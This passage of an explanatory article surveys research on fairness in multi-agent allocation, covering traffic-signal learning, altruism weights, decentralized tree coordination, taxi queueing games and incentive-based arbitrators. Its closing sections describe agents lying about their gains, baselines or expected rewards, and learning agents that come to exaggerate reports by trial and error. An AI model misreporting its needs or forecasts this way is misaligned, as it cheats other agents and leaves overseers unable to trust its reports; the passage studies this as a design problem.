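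In traffic, fairer training has sometimes come with shorter average waits. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) simulates 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where self-driving cars decide whether to stop or go. The cars earn reward for clearing their own queue and lose reward when queue lengths differ between approaches to the junction. Islam and Li measure *starvation*, the longest period in which the average wait on some approach stays above 60 seconds. When 90% of cars were self-driving, starvation lasted 139.5 seconds, compared with 374.8 under an earlier learning method and the full 500 seconds measured with ordinary traffic lights. The average wait was 3.71 seconds, compared with 7.09 with traffic lights. Sending self-driving cars to junctions that had too few of them reduced starvation further, to 69.7 seconds. When only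 40% of cars were self-driving, the same step increased starvation from 242.5 to 281.0 seconds.

The fairness penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Islam and Li also gave the cars warnings of possible collisions, and they didn't test the two changes separately. The share of moves that a safety system had to block fell from 20.58% under the earlier method to 2.85%. Equal queue lengths also don't guarantee equal waits, since a single car on a quiet road is a very short queue no matter how long it has waited. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) had already warned that rewards based on queue length can leave some vehicles waiting intolerably long.

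### How much must agents care about others?

A city can choose the rewards for its own traffic lights, but a delivery company has little reason to reward its robots for a rival's success. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much weight agents would have to give each other for cooperation to last.

Suppose two robots from different companies keep meeting at narrow doors. Each makes three deliveries an hour if both take turns, and two if both push ahead. If only one pushes, it makes four and the other makes one. Selfish robots both push, although both would do better by taking turns.

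Let each robot add to the logarithm of its own deliveries a fraction of the logarithm of the other's. In the formula that Xu and colleagues derive, taking turns is stable once this fraction reaches

log(4/3) / log(3/1) ≈ 0.26.

The numerator reflects what a robot gains by pushing, and the denominator reflects what the other robot loses. If the robots counted plain deliveries instead, the fraction would have to be 0.5, because the robot that pushes gains one delivery and the other robot loses two. With logarithms, the harm is nearly four times the gain instead of twice, because pushing multiplies one robot's deliveries by 4/3 and divides the other's by 3. In this example, robots need less altruism under a fair objective than under a utilitarian one. They still need some, and a company could gain by setting the fraction to zero while its rival kept to 0.26.

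### Coordination without a central planner

Agents willing to cooperate may still not want to hand their decisions, or all their data, to a central program like the ones that plan fair paths for robots. In *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026), agents coordinate by exchanging totals. Each agent has a short list of plans, such as timetables for a household's appliances, and a discomfort score for each plan. The agents try to minimise a weighted sum of the inefficiency of the combined plans, the average discomfort, and unfairness, measured as the standard deviation of discomfort.

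The agents form a tree, in which each one communicates only with the agent above it and up to two below. In each round:

1. Starting at the bottom, each agent receives proposed changes from below, in the form of totals for each branch.
2. It decides which of these changes to accept and which of its own plans to choose, so that the weighted cost is as low as possible. It then passes the new totals up.
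3. The agent at the top makes its choice final and sends the result down.
4. An agent keeps its new plan only if the agents above accepted the change. Otherwise it goes back to its previous plan.

To measure unfairness as the standard deviation of their discomfort scores, agents need to pass on only two sums, not each agent's score. If k is the sum of all N scores and K is the sum of their squares, the standard deviation is √(K/N − (k/N)²).

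Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 artificial agents with 16 plans each, 1,000 users of a bicycle-sharing scheme with up to 23 possible trips each, and households with ten electricity schedules each. They report 5,600 households in one place and 1,000 in another. They tried 5,151 combinations of weights on each dataset, and the costs settled within 35 rounds.

Agents that pursued only efficiency ended up with unequal discomfort, while those that pursued only comfort had equal discomfort but did not coordinate. Pursuing only fairness made discomfort much more even and, according to Nikolić and colleagues, preserved significant efficiency. Fairness and efficiency conflicted in the artificial data, but less so in the real data. For the bicycles, only 17 of the 5,151 results were *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other result was better on one measure without being worse on another.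 For the households, the Pareto-optimal results differed mainly in fairness, so a planner could probably make discomfort more equal while giving up little on the other measures. The bicycle findings are hard to interpret, because the paper describes discomfort there as even from the start but concludes that pursuing efficiency alone overburdened a small group.

The household data also show a weakness in measuring unfairness by the standard deviation of discomfort. A household's usual schedule has a discomfort of 0, and every alternative scores between 0.93 and 0.99. If a tenth of households switch to the mildest alternative, average discomfort is 0.09 and unfairness is 0.28. If all of them switch, average discomfort rises to 0.93 and unfairness falls to zero. An operator who gave fairness a high weight would need to give comfort some weight too, or a change that made every household equally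 uncomfortable could count as an improvement.

### Queueing for the best job

When nobody coordinates, agents often compete by waiting. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2020) studies agents who, like taxi drivers, return for another job whenever they finish one.

Suppose 200 taxis can choose between two kinds of trip, each lasting an hour. Airport trips pay 2, but only 100 passengers an hour want one. City trips pay 1 and are always available. If all the taxis go to the airport, each waits an hour for a passenger and drives for an hour, so it earns 2 every two hours. That is the same hourly rate as in the city, so no driver gains by leaving. The taxis earn 200 an hour in total, although they could earn 300 if half of them worked in the city.

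Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove that when all agents are alike, the best possible total is at most twice the total at equilibrium. At equilibrium, putting one more waiting agent to work would add no more than agents already earn on average, since otherwise one would leave the queue to work. Each further agent put to work adds the same amount or less, so even if nearly all the agents are waiting, putting them all to work can at most double the total. One case that comes close to this limit is 100 taxis queuing for one trip an hour that pays 100, when each could earn 1 an hour in the city. Together they earn 100 an hour, but they could earn 199 if 99 of them drove in the city instead.

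When agents gain different amounts from a task, the loss from queueing has no limit. Suppose a server can complete 100 tasks an hour, each of which takes an hour. Each agent in a first group of 100 gains 100 from a completed task, and each agent in a second group of 10,000 gains 1. An allocator who served only the first group would produce a benefit of 10,000 an hour. In a queue, the first group gets a share in proportion to its numbers, about one task an hour, and the total benefit is 198 an hour. Raising the first group's gain and the second group's size can make the ratio between these two totals as large as one likes.

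The same equilibrium is much better by the standard of proportional fairness. Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove that it divides rewards in a proportionally fair way, given how many agents are working at a time. In the server example, every agent gets the same number of tasks. The unlimited loss appears only if benefits to the two groups can be compared unit for unit.

Prices can remove the waste. If each airport trip costs a driver 1, both kinds of trip earn a net 1 an hour, and the drivers have no reason to queue. They earn 300 and pay 100, which leaves them with 200, the same as when they queued. As with road tolls, the drivers gain only if they get the money back, which is impossible with time spent in a queue.

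### Misreported needs

Queueing wastes time, but agents in a queue gain nothing by lying about the value of their tasks. If one group in the server example claimed that its tasks were worth twice as much, the equilibrium would stay the same. An allocator who served the most valuable tasks first would have to take such claims into account. Airlines used to withhold news of cancellations because reporting them helped competitors. Karma deals with false claims by making agents spend tokens to get priority.

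Which lie benefits a program depends on the fairness rule. Suppose two programs share 12 hours of computer time, and each has a true gain of 1 per hour. Program B reports its gain honestly. The table shows how many hours program A receives for different reports.

| A's reported gain per hour | Largest sum | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 6, if the allocator splits ties | 6 | 6 |
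| 2 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

A benefits from exaggerating its gain when the allocator maximises the sum. Under max-min fairness, A benefits from understating its gain, because the allocator then gives it more time to compensate. Neither lie helps A under proportional fairness, but lying about its baseline does. If A claims that it needs four hours of preparation before it gains anything, the allocator maximises (a − 4)(12 − a), where a is A's time, and gives A eight hours.

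The rules also differ in how much an allocator has to know about each agent.

| Rule | What the allocator must know | A lie that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Least total minutes | Which trip the agent is making | A false destination |
| Least total harm | How much a minute matters to the agent | Exaggerated urgency |
| Max-min fairness | How well off the agent would be | Exaggerated hardship |
| Proportional fairness | The agent's benefit above a baseline | A false baseline |
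| Original order | When the agent was due | Reserving places it doesn't need |
| Karma | The agent's bids and tokens | Registering twice |
| Queueing | Who is waiting | Queueing under several names |

An allocator can check some of this information, for example by using cameras to record how long a car has waited or a timetable to see when a flight was due. Urgency and discomfort are much harder to verify, and several recent methods depend on them. Nikolić and colleagues assume that agents have some incentive to be altruistic. A household that gave every schedule except its favourite the highest discomfort score would usually keep its favourite, and others would have to adjust.

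*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) addresses the same problem in a system with a central arbitrator. Each agent reports how much long-term reward it expects from every action. The arbitrator adds a bonus for actions that make returns fairer, and a correction that discourages well-off agents from taking something that would improve fairness more if another agent had it. In a four-agent version of the job example, keeping the job with one agent earns 100 in total, and constant turn-taking earns 50. The best equal plan earns 96, or 24 each, and with the right settings the arbitrator came close to that total without planning all 100 steps in advance.

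These results depend on agents reporting their expected rewards honestly. An agent that inflated its reports could win more often. Even if its designer is honest, an agent that learns from its own return and can influence its reports may learn to exaggerate through trial and error. The arbitrator could compare each agent's past forecasts with the rewards it later received, but only where it can measure those rewards itself.
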